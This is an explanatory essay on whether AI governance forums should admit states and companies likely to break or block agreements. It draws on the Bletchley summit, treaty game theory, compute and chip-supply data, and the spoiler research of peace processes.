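# Should AI Governance Forums Include Actors Likely to Defect or Obstruct?

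## What is being decided when a forum chooses its members

AI governance means making and applying rules for artificial intelligence, such as laws, technical standards, company pledges and agreements between states. Much of this happens in forums, which are standing or one-off bodies where governments, companies or both discuss or agree on rules. Whoever convenes a forum has to decide whom to include, and the hard cases are governments and companies that may later break the rules or stop the others from agreeing on any. Leaving such an actor out may mean the rules don't cover the conduct that matters most, but including it may lead to weaker rules, or to rules that it ignores.

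Britain faced this choice in 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It invited China in September. The foreign minister, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while shutting out a leading AI nation, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. The public had just learned of the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that Britain had earlier barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. She wrote in a letter quoted in City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by what the summit agreed. Sunak (2023), in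 *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, had already said that morning that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended and signed a general declaration on the first day, but on the second it stayed out of an agreement on testing new models.

### Defection and obstruction

Truss's objection concerned defection, which means openly or secretly breaking a commitment one has accepted. Before the summit, the legal scholar Anu Bradford wrote in Project Syndicate that a summit without China would have limited impact, but that one with China could no longer take up subjects that concern democracies, such as governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens. Her worry is closer to obstruction, which means using a seat, a vote or outside pressure to stop or weaken what others would agree to.

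Actors can obstruct a deal while it is being negotiated and defect from it once it is made. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states starts with a bargaining problem. Several possible deals would leave everyone better off than no deal, but the states rank those deals differently, and each can hold out in the hope that the others will concede. Once they settle on a deal, they have to enforce it. Fearon models enforcement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each side gains in the short run by cheating although both do better if neither cheats.

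Obstruction and defection call for different remedies. A convener can respond to obstruction by changing the decision rule, moving the work to a smaller group, or offering something in return for consent. To deter defection, it needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. Inspectors can't help until there is a text to inspect against, and majority voting doesn't stop a member from voting yes and then cheating.

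The remedies can also conflict. Earlier theorists held that cooperation gets easier the more states expect to keep dealing with one another, because a cheat then has more to lose. Fearon accepts this for enforcement but shows that the same expectation can make bargaining harder, since states have more reason to delay and hold out for better terms when a deal will last. A permanent forum might therefore see less defection but more obstruction than a one-off summit. Stubbornness over a text also seems to be weak evidence of bad faith, because a government that expects a rule to bind it has good reason to contest the wording, while one that means to cheat can sign quickly.

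### Breadth, depth and hollowing out

Breadth is how many of the relevant actors take part in an agreement. A treaty to clean up the Black Sea, for example, has reason to include only the states that border it (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*). A holdout is an actor that stays outside an agreement whose success depends partly on its conduct, whether it refused to join or was never invited.

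Depth is how much an agreement changes what its members would otherwise have done. The idea comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who wrote *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* in response to scholars impressed by how well states comply with treaties. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts, finds that orchestras with a quarter of the usual rehearsals play as accurately as the rest, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may just have switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to choose treaties they can easily keep.

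Their numerical example shows why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent, and each responds to a violation by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two such periods is enough to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The temptation to defect grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper agreement needs stronger enforcement.

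By this measure the summit's general text was broad and shallow. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which they resolved to cooperate, study the risks together and build policies suited to their own circumstances. It contains no limits, deadlines or inspections. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that critics who thought Britain could never get an agreement with China were wrong. He was right about the signature, but Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, and the declaration contained very little that China or any other signatory could break.

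Hollowing out is a loss of depth caused by concessions that the others make to win or keep a participant. It can happen without any obstruction, for instance if a host drops a subject in advance so that a guest will come. Gilligan illustrates this with an example from later work by Downs and colleagues. Eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote by majority on a single limit for everybody. If all eleven join, the limit is the one state six prefers, but if only the first five join, it is the much stricter one state three prefers.

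Gilligan disputes how general this result is. It depends on every member having to accept the same limit, which many treaties don't require. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, gave each country its own target for greenhouse gases. In Gilligan's own model, where members can take on different duties, a reluctant state no longer weakens the others' commitments, and excluding it only loses any cuts it would have made. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, also call the supposed trade-off too simple, because depth has several dimensions. For a convener, this means the risk of hollowing out depends on the forum's design. The risk would be greater with a single worldwide threshold for testing AI models than with separate national commitments, at least if Gilligan's assumptions hold.

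### Four things that "inclusion" can mean

People who argue about including an actor may mean different things by inclusion: a seat at the talks, a vote, a signature, or submission to inspection. At the two-day Bletchley summit, some participants were included in one of these ways but not in others.

China took part in more of the summit than Britain made public. Before the summit, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that Chinese officials would not be invited to the second day, which Britain meant for like-minded countries. But *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (Reuters, 2023) reported that the Chinese science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended that day's ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed him, and he did not appear in the group photograph.

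So he had a seat at a meeting whose results China did not sign. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that day, lists as participants ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed.

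A vote gives a member a share in the decision. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treat membership (who is in) and control (who decides) as separate dimensions of how states design international institutions, and a convener can vary one without the other. A vote need not carry a veto. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations. Under a consensus rule, where any one member's objection stops a decision, that vote would have blocked the appointments.

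Inspection means letting outsiders check what an actor is doing. The companies at Bletchley agreed to deepen Britain's existing access to their models, but the agreement was voluntary, and the chair's statement left testing to each country's own legal framework. An actor can also face inspection without having had a seat or a vote, as companies do when a legislature regulates them.

These distinctions give the convener more options than inviting or excluding an actor. If the convener fears obstruction, it can offer the actor a seat without a vote. If it fears defection, it can let the actor sign only if the actor accepts inspection, because otherwise the actor could claim credit for a rule while nobody could tell whether it was complying.

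### Three kinds of forum

How much a difficult member can damage a forum depends on what the forum does. Some forums exchange information, such as the UN panel, whose 40 experts will publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities and risks, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Others set standards, as the G7 group of rich democracies did in October 2023 with a code of conduct for AI developers. Others impose limits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assess risks, keep logs and give the authorities access to internal data on request.

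Members of a forum for sharing information have few commitments to break. The main risk, as the Conservative MP Bob Seeley told Forrest and Devlin, is that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". Seeley, a critic of Beijing, still thought the invitation was broadly good news. Standards are at greater risk of being watered down, because members usually negotiate one text for everybody. Limits tempt members to cheat, since a member that secretly exceeds a limit gains an advantage over those that respect it. The case for broad membership is therefore easiest to make for information and hardest for limits, although an absent actor can also do the most harm when the forum sets limits.

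### The two views

The strongest short case for inclusion is that rules which do not bind the most dangerous actors do not reduce the danger. Petropoulos, in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argued that everyone is only as safe as the least cautious developer anywhere allows. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, drew on an expert workshop held before the summit to argue that China would be more likely to adopt rules it could regard as partly its own work, and that its AI policy might not stay open to influence for long. They expected export controls on advanced chips to delay China's ability to build high-risk models but not to prevent it.

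The case for exclusion is that those same actors will weaken the rules or use them as cover. One workshop participant thought that China's presence would make the summit less productive, and Garfinkel and Heim conceded that some subjects might not be discussed freely with Chinese officials in the room. The worry about cover appears in interviews in Henshall's *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that taking part in safety talks might give Beijing time to develop its own AI. He also said that American diplomats see China as regularly subordinating shared problems, such as climate, to its rivalry with the United States, though this is only one side's perception. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative drew a different conclusion, pointing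 out that Washington and Moscow were on bad terms in 1968 but still cooperated on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their main disagreement is over whether a rival can keep one common interest separate from the rest of the quarrel.

The arguments for inclusion and exclusion are both incomplete. Supporters of inclusion want to bind dangerous actors, but a seat in a forum doesn't bind anyone, so they have to explain how talks would lead to commitments that hold. Supporters of exclusion show that including an actor may fail, but not that the other members can achieve much alone. Sometimes they can. The testing agreement asked governments to evaluate models built in their own countries, and little of that depended on China.

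Companies raise the same problem. Hall and Ray (2023) wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* that rules are unlikely to work unless the leaders of private technology firms accept them. They also wrote that American technology companies were helping to steer discussion towards long-term catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as misinformation and copyright infringement. If both claims are right, the firms whose support a forum most needs are also well placed to narrow its agenda.

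### Why AI makes the choice harder

Few actors work at the frontier of AI. Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology at George Washington University, told Henshall in 2023 that the United States and China were the two major players in some of the most advanced models. There were also few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, and the ten firms at Bletchley included most of the best known. In a group this small, each absence leaves a large gap, but each member also knows how much the others need it, which gives it a strong bargaining position.

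The harm also crosses borders. A dangerous model costs little to copy, Petropoulos noted, so people far from its developer could misuse it. By contrast, when the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989, Gilligan notes, its members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of those chemicals, and the states outside could do damage only in proportion to what they used. Market share is a poorer guide to danger in AI if one careless developer could release a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

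When harm crosses borders, outsiders also gain from members' restraint. Gilligan separates benefits that members can keep from outsiders, such as lower tariffs, from those they cannot, such as cleaner air. If a group of states held back from building a dangerous kind of AI, everyone would be somewhat safer, including a holdout that carried on. But members can withhold test results, technical help and advanced chips. A forum that deals only in restraint therefore gives a reluctant actor little reason to join, while one that also controls something valuable can offer access to it in return for joining.

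A convener can take the decision in steps. It first has to work out what the agreement would lose without the actor, and then why the actor resists, because a government that fears its rivals will turn a rule against it needs a different offer from one that wants no rule at all. Peace negotiators have long experience of judging why armed groups try to wreck a settlement. The convener can then set the terms of entry and the consequences of staying out, choose a decision rule that stops any one member from blocking the rest, and settle in advance what happens to a member that joins and cheats. The answers may differ between a rival state and a company, or between a channel for reporting AI incidents and a limit on AI development.

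## Working out what an agreement loses without the actor

A convener can start by asking how much worse an agreement would be without the difficult actor. Economists have studied this mainly for environmental treaties, which resemble AI agreements between states in that no court or police force can compel a government to join or to keep its word. Scott Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource.

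### Ten states and a coalition of four

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to hold back from some dangerous activity. A state that holds back loses 3.5 units and gives each of the ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state holding back alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so it doesn't hold back. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, a net gain of 6.5.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses this set-up with other numbers to work out how many states would sign a treaty. It assumes that signatories choose together whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If three states signed, each would give up 3.5 by holding back and get only 3 in return, so they would agree to do nothing. If four signed, each would get 4, a net gain of 0.5, so four is the smallest group that would hold back.

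*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) defines an agreement as internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The group of four meets both conditions. If one member left, the other three would no longer gain from restraint and would stop, so the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider already gets 4 without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 5 but give up 3.5, leaving it with 1.5, so it stays out.

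An agreement with five members is not stable. Each member gets 1.5, but any of them could leave and get 4 instead, because the remaining four would still benefit from restraint.

The six outsiders therefore gain 4 each and the four members 0.5 each. Together the ten states gain 26 of a possible 65. Adding more states wouldn't enlarge the coalition. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) calculates that with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, the stable coalition has three members, however many other states there are.

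For a convener, the value of an actor in this model depends on how many others have already joined. If only three states are willing, the agreement depends on a fourth, since without it no state holds back. If four have joined, a fifth adds only 1 to the payoff of each of the other nine states. Even a state that isn't hostile has a reason to refuse, because every state would rather be one of the six outsiders. Each therefore does better by refusing early and convincingly and letting others fill the four places.

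Barrett finds that agreements attract the most members when there is least to gain. In the table, there are still ten states and the benefit is still 1, but the cost of restraint varies. The gains are totals for all ten states.

| Cost of restraint per state | Stable number of members | Gain if all ten held back | Gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
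| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, a small group is better off continuing without the others, so its members can't credibly threaten to stop. When restraint requires a large sacrifice, everyone stays in because the agreement would collapse if anyone left, but the agreement is then barely worth having.

An exception is a danger so large that each state would act even if no one else did. In the example, this would happen if a state gained more than 3.5 from its own restraint. Barrett thinks the rich countries were in this position over ozone-depleting chemicals, and that the harder task was to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to them. The general result also depends on his assumptions, including that all states are alike. Other theorists, using more general assumptions about costs, have found conditions under which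 large coalitions hold together even when the gains are large.

### A penalty that would hold all ten

A state that leaves a coalition of ten saves its cost of 3.5 and loses the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so its payoff rises from 6.5 to 9. A penalty of at least 2.5 on outsiders would cancel that gain and keep all ten states in the coalition.

The other nine can't impose this penalty by abandoning restraint. Each of them would get 5.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so nobody would believe the threat. Barrett noted in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that harsher punishments also tend to hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the punishments less credible. He pointed out that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to take part. The penalty has to come from something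 else the members control, such as trade or access to technology.

Penalties of that sort usually grow with the number of members. Suppose each member can impose a loss of 0.5 on each outsider. With four members, an outsider loses 2, which is less than the 2.5 it saves by staying out, so the coalition stays at four. With six members, an outsider loses 3, so each remaining state does better by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg call the number at which this happens a tipping point. In their laboratory experiments, linking the two issues was more likely to succeed when it took effect only after enough players had voted for it. A convener with such a penalty might therefore leave the most reluctant states until last, if it can first find six willing ones.

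Barrett also found that a penalty strong enough to stop states from staying out of an agreement is strong enough to stop members from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is act as it would outside the agreement. If so, being likely to defect is not by itself a reason to exclude an actor. But Barrett assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, and a state or company might be able to hide a dangerous AI project.

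### Strict rules for four developers or weak rules for five

In the ten-state example, the four members lose a little when a fifth state stays out, but their rules don't change. A convener often faces a harder choice between strict rules without an actor and weaker rules with it. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose each of five AI developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and strict rules would cut this to 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is one minus the chance that all five avoid one. If four accept the rules and the fifth accepts none, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − (0.995⁴ × 0.98), or about 3.9 percent.

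Now suppose the fifth developer will join only if the rules are relaxed for everyone, leaving each developer with a 1.2 percent risk. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − 0.988⁵, or about 5.9 percent, so it would be safer to leave the fifth developer out. Including it reduces the chance of a disaster only if the weaker standard keeps each developer's risk below about 0.8 percent.

The answer changes if the outsider is unusually careless. If its risk is 6 percent, strict rules for the other four leave a total risk of about 7.9 percent. Weak rules for all five are then the better choice, provided they bring the outsider down to 1.2 percent like the others. The two options are equally good when the outsider's risk is about 4 percent.

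| Arrangement | Total yearly risk if the fifth developer's own risk is 2% | Total yearly risk if it is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| No rules for anyone | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Strict rules for four, none for the fifth | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Weak rules for all five | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Strict rules for four, weak rules for the fifth | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Strict rules for all five | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The careless developer's participation is worth the most, but only if it complies. If it signs the weak rules and keeps its own risk at 6 percent while the other four relax to 1.2 percent, the total risk is about 10.4 percent, which is worse than leaving it out. Weakening the rules to include it lowers the total risk only if it cuts its own risk to below about 3.3 percent.

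In both columns, setting strict rules for four members and weak rules for the fifth does better than excluding the fifth, which fits Gilligan's case for letting members take on different duties. But the four may not agree to stricter rules than a competitor faces, in which case the convener faces the original choice again.

The calculation leaves out at least three things that could change the answer. It treats the five risks as independent, but developers who use similar methods may share the same undiscovered flaw. In the extreme case, the safer developers would have a disaster only in years when the riskiest one did, so the total risk would equal the riskiest developer's risk: 2 percent with the fifth developer outside and 1.2 percent with weak rules for all. Correlated risks therefore strengthen the case for inclusion.

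The calculation also ignores racing. Strict rules may slow down the four members, who may then cut corners if the outsider catches up or pulls ahead. If this raised their own risk from 0.5 to 1 percent, exclusion would lose its whole advantage over weak rules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, treats this competitive pressure as a separate problem from free riding on other people's safety work.

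Racing also affects who will join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to enter an AI treaty as a choice between cooperating and racing. A state that is far ahead may refuse if it puts a high value on winning and thinks a catastrophe unlikely. But under plausible assumptions, joining can be worthwhile even for a state with an 80 percent chance of winning, and the state that is behind can offer concessions to make joining more attractive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

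Finally, the calculation assumes that the developers learn nothing from accidents and the yearly risks never change. On that assumption, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 33 percent with the fifth developer outside and 45 percent with weak rules for all. Real risks would probably change, because a small accident early on could lead all five developers, including the outsider, to take more care. How much the outsider learned might depend on whether the members shared their accident reports with it. A convener can share those reports without giving the outsider any say over the rules.

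### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

How much an agreement loses without an actor also depends on how the actors' efforts combine. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett distinguishes three ways countries supply a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it.

For some goods, only the total effort matters. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. If a country is absent, the others lose whatever it would have contributed, as in the ten-state example.

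Other goods depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so one country's failure would have defeated the whole eradication campaign. The campaign cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, but it still came close to failing. Some poor countries wanted to eliminate the disease but lacked the means, so they needed help rather than threats. Barrett doubts that a treaty is always the right tool for such goods, since treaties let countries stay out and these goods need everyone.

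A third group depends on the best single effort. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines with money from an American charity, and the whole world uses them. Their development did not depend on any other country taking part.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the idea of a public good helps in thinking about advanced AI, drawing on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. AI safety seems to include all three kinds of public good, so whether an actor matters can depend on the subject.

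Research on how to test models or make them safer is closest to a best-shot good. If one laboratory publishes a reliable test, everyone can use it. A forum for sharing such work therefore loses little when a weak contributor stays away, but it could lose a lot if the absent actor had the best researchers. Applying the test is not a best-shot good, because each developer has to do that for itself.

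Keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands is closer to a weakest-link good. Once one developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run it and other developers' restraint no longer matters much. Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in one country endangers the rest. He therefore expected countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

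Accidents fall in between. When the five developers' risks are small and similar, they nearly add up, so each developer's caution lowers the total. When one developer is far more careless than the rest, it accounts for most of the remaining risk, about three quarters in the example with the 6 percent outsider. With five similar developers, strict rules for four cut the total risk from 9.6 to 3.9 percent even though the fifth does nothing. Petropoulos's argument before the Bletchley summit, that everyone is only as safe as the least cautious developer, therefore goes too far for accidents. It is more convincing for dangerous models that anyone can copy.

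Racing doesn't fit any of the three types well. The pressure on members depends on how close the outsider is to them, so a distant competitor puts little on them, however careless it is.

### Whose absence would matter most

Computing power is the easiest input to measure, and most of it is in the United States. According to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

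A limit on large-scale AI development would therefore leave most of that development uncovered if the United States did not join. If only China stayed out, the limit would still cover most of the world's computing power, but not the second-largest centre of AI development. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats both countries' membership as a condition of any workable agreement.

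Ownership is concentrated in a few companies too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, which build leading models, rent most of the computing power they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A forum that includes developers but not their suppliers leaves out companies that could see, and perhaps stop, a very large training run. If a developer refuses to take part, a forum may still be able to reach it through its supplier.

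The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Taiwan has few leading AI developers, but a limit on computing power could depend more on its cooperation than on that of most countries that have them. Its disputed status makes its membership awkward in any treaty that includes China.

Capability is spread more widely than computing power. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

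How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests that developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyberattacks and other computer security tasks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI Security Institute.

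A model that is some months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in Epoch AI's security tests, and Semafor noted that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

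Based on these figures, China's absence would probably weaken an agreement on releasing dangerous models much more than one on computing power. If the other developers agreed never to release a model with some dangerous capability, and Chinese companies kept publishing theirs at the current lag, the agreement would delay the capability's release by only four to ten months. That could be enough time to fix software or prepare defences. The estimate is rough, because the current lag comes from a race in which followers can learn from the leaders. If the leaders stopped, the followers might catch up within months and then progress more slowly.

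By contrast, most governments could stay out of an agreement to limit frontier development without much direct effect on the risk. They might have other good claims to a seat, for instance because an accident would harm their citizens.

### Leakage

An agreement can also lead an outsider to do more of the restricted activity than it otherwise would. This is called leakage, because the activity shifts from members to non-members. If some countries cut their emissions, for example, their energy-intensive industries become more expensive, so production moves elsewhere and emissions there rise (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

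Leakage leaves the members worse off in both earlier examples. If a quarter of each state's restraint leaked away, the benefit of that restraint in the ten-state example would drop from 1 to 0.75. Four members would then each gain 3 but give up 3.5, so the coalition would need a fifth member to be worthwhile. In the five-developer example, strict rules for four developers would lose their advantage over weak rules for all five if enough work moved to the outsider to raise its risk from 2 to 4 percent.

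Fear of leakage can also weaken an agreement. Barrett argues that it was one reason why the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Canada and Japan, which worried about losing industry, then demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb as a condition of ratifying. They got it, which kept them in the treaty but reduced its effect. The absence of one large actor had weakened the terms for those who stayed, even though it was no longer negotiating.

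AI development may move outside an agreement less easily than heavy industry, because it needs chips that few places can supply in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If members of an agreement restricted training at home and controlled chip exports, the largest projects would have few places to go.

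Smugglers evade the controls, though. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Part of the evidence is a mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

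Work could also move between companies inside a member country. Epoch AI notes that the top AI laboratories don't use much of the world's AI computing power. If an agreement covered only today's leading companies, another company could rent chips they don't use and hire some of their staff. A limit on anyone using more than a set amount of computing power would leave less room for this than a pledge signed by named companies.

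The Montreal Protocol reduced leakage by limiting each country's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals as well as its production, so a factory that moved abroad couldn't freely sell its output back. A similar rule for AI would cover the models that companies sell in members' markets, wherever they developed them. It would give foreign companies a reason to comply but would do little about models that people can download for free.

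Leakage also changes which actors matter. Malaysia is not a leading developer of AI models, so its absence would hardly matter if each country were assessed only on the risk it creates itself. But if chips pass through Malaysia on their way to a country that has refused to join, a limit on computing power may depend more on Malaysia's customs officers than on the signature of a country with a small AI industry.

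## Finding out why an actor defects or obstructs

A government that rejects an inspection clause may object only to that clause, be holding out for a better deal, or want no rule at all. These motives can produce the same behaviour in a meeting, but they call for different responses. A concession that satisfies a government with a single objection gains nothing from a government that wants no rule, and it weakens the text for everyone else.

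Peace negotiators have the same difficulty with armed groups. The political scientist Stephen John Stedman uses the term "spoiler" for a leader or party that sees a negotiated peace as a threat to its power, beliefs or interests and uses violence to undermine it (Stedman 1997, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*). A slightly different version of the article, Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), explains that spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a peace. Peace creates spoilers because the parties to a civil war rarely all come to want it at the same time, and some of them lose by it.

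Stedman thought that a mediator has to find out what kind of party it is facing. He argued against two simpler theories, which he thought ignored how much parties differ. In one, parties break peace agreements only because they fear attack once they have disarmed, so outside guarantees should be enough to keep them in. In the other, everyone in a civil war wants total power, so neither guarantees nor concessions will help.

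### Limited, greedy and total aims

Limited spoilers want something specific, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or safety for their followers. They may still refuse to compromise on it, and may make heavy sacrifices to get it. Total spoilers want all the power and do not change their aims, so if they sign an agreement, they do it to gain an advantage. Greedy spoilers fall between the two. Their aims grow when the losses and risks are low and shrink when they are high.

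Stedman also distinguishes between spoilers inside and outside an agreement. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry out its main obligations. It usually works by stealth, complying enough to look sincere while keeping its army ready, because it wants the process to last for as long as it gains strength from it. An outside spoiler has either been excluded by the others or excluded itself, and it tends to attack openly, for instance by assassinating moderates. In an AI forum, the nearest equivalents would be a member that defects in secret and a holdout that campaigns against the agreement.

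The number of spoilers matters because a measure that weakens one can strengthen another. It also matters whether the resistance comes from the leader or the followers. If it comes from the leader, a new leader can change the party's aims. In Zimbabwe's civil war, a settlement became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of government. If it comes from the followers, the leader may want peace but fear his own side.

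Mediators in the 1990s used three main strategies for dealing with spoilers. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it asks for, such as protection, a larger share of the benefits or recognition of its cause. Socialisation means setting standards of behaviour, such as respect for election results, and using persuasion, rewards and penalties to get the spoiler to adopt them. Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its power to do harm.

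Coercion can involve threats or force, but Stedman found two other versions more common. Mediators can threaten to withdraw their peacekeepers and support from the whole process. They can also use what he calls the departing-train strategy, declaring the spoiler's demands illegitimate and making clear that the process will go ahead with or without it.

Inducement suits a limited spoiler if the other parties can accept its demands. With a greedy spoiler, inducement alone leads to further demands, so Stedman recommends long-term socialisation, with penalties that set a limit and some concessions to the spoiler's real security needs. Nobody can satisfy a total spoiler. Concessions reward it and threats rarely change its behaviour, so the remaining options are to use force or to go ahead without it, which Stedman calls the "departing train" strategy. However, he found that mediators tended to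 use inducement by default, without asking what kind of spoiler they faced.

### Five attempts to manage spoilers

In October 1992, Mozambique's government made peace with RENAMO, a guerrilla movement that South Africa had trained, after a civil war that had killed 800,000 people. RENAMO soon boycotted the peace process for three months. Mediators told the UN's representative, Aldo Ajello, that RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for a just cause. Leaders of neighbouring countries therefore met him and treated him as a national politician. Ajello also had $15 million from Italy to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and he could make the money conditional on RENAMO complying at each step.

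The concessions kept RENAMO in the process but also encouraged new demands. When it tried to boycott the October 1994 election, South Africa and Zimbabwe warned Dhlakama that they would not accept obstruction. RENAMO ran, lost, and took its seats in parliament. Stedman counts this as inducement of a limited spoiler, though the inducement succeeded only alongside socialisation and a threat at the end.

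Inducement failed in Angola. The rebel movement UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, signed a peace agreement in 1991, lost a September 1992 election that the UN judged free of fraud, and went back to war. American diplomats in Angola believed Savimbi wanted complete power and called for an ultimatum backed by the threat of force, but officials in Washington believed he wanted a better deal and pressed the election's winners to share power with him. Stedman argues that this pressure convinced Savimbi that other countries would tolerate his return to war. By the time he resumed negotiations in November 1993, 300,000 Angolans had died.

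The UN faced two spoilers in Cambodia. The Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed nearly two million people, signed the Paris peace accords in 1991, but in June 1992 it refused to disarm. It wanted the UN to expel all ethnic Vietnamese and to dismantle the administration of the State of Cambodia, the government in Phnom Penh. Yasushi Akashi, the head of the UN mission, discussed these demands with the Khmer Rouge and concluded that expelling the Vietnamese would violate human rights and that the UN lacked the staff to replace the government's administration.

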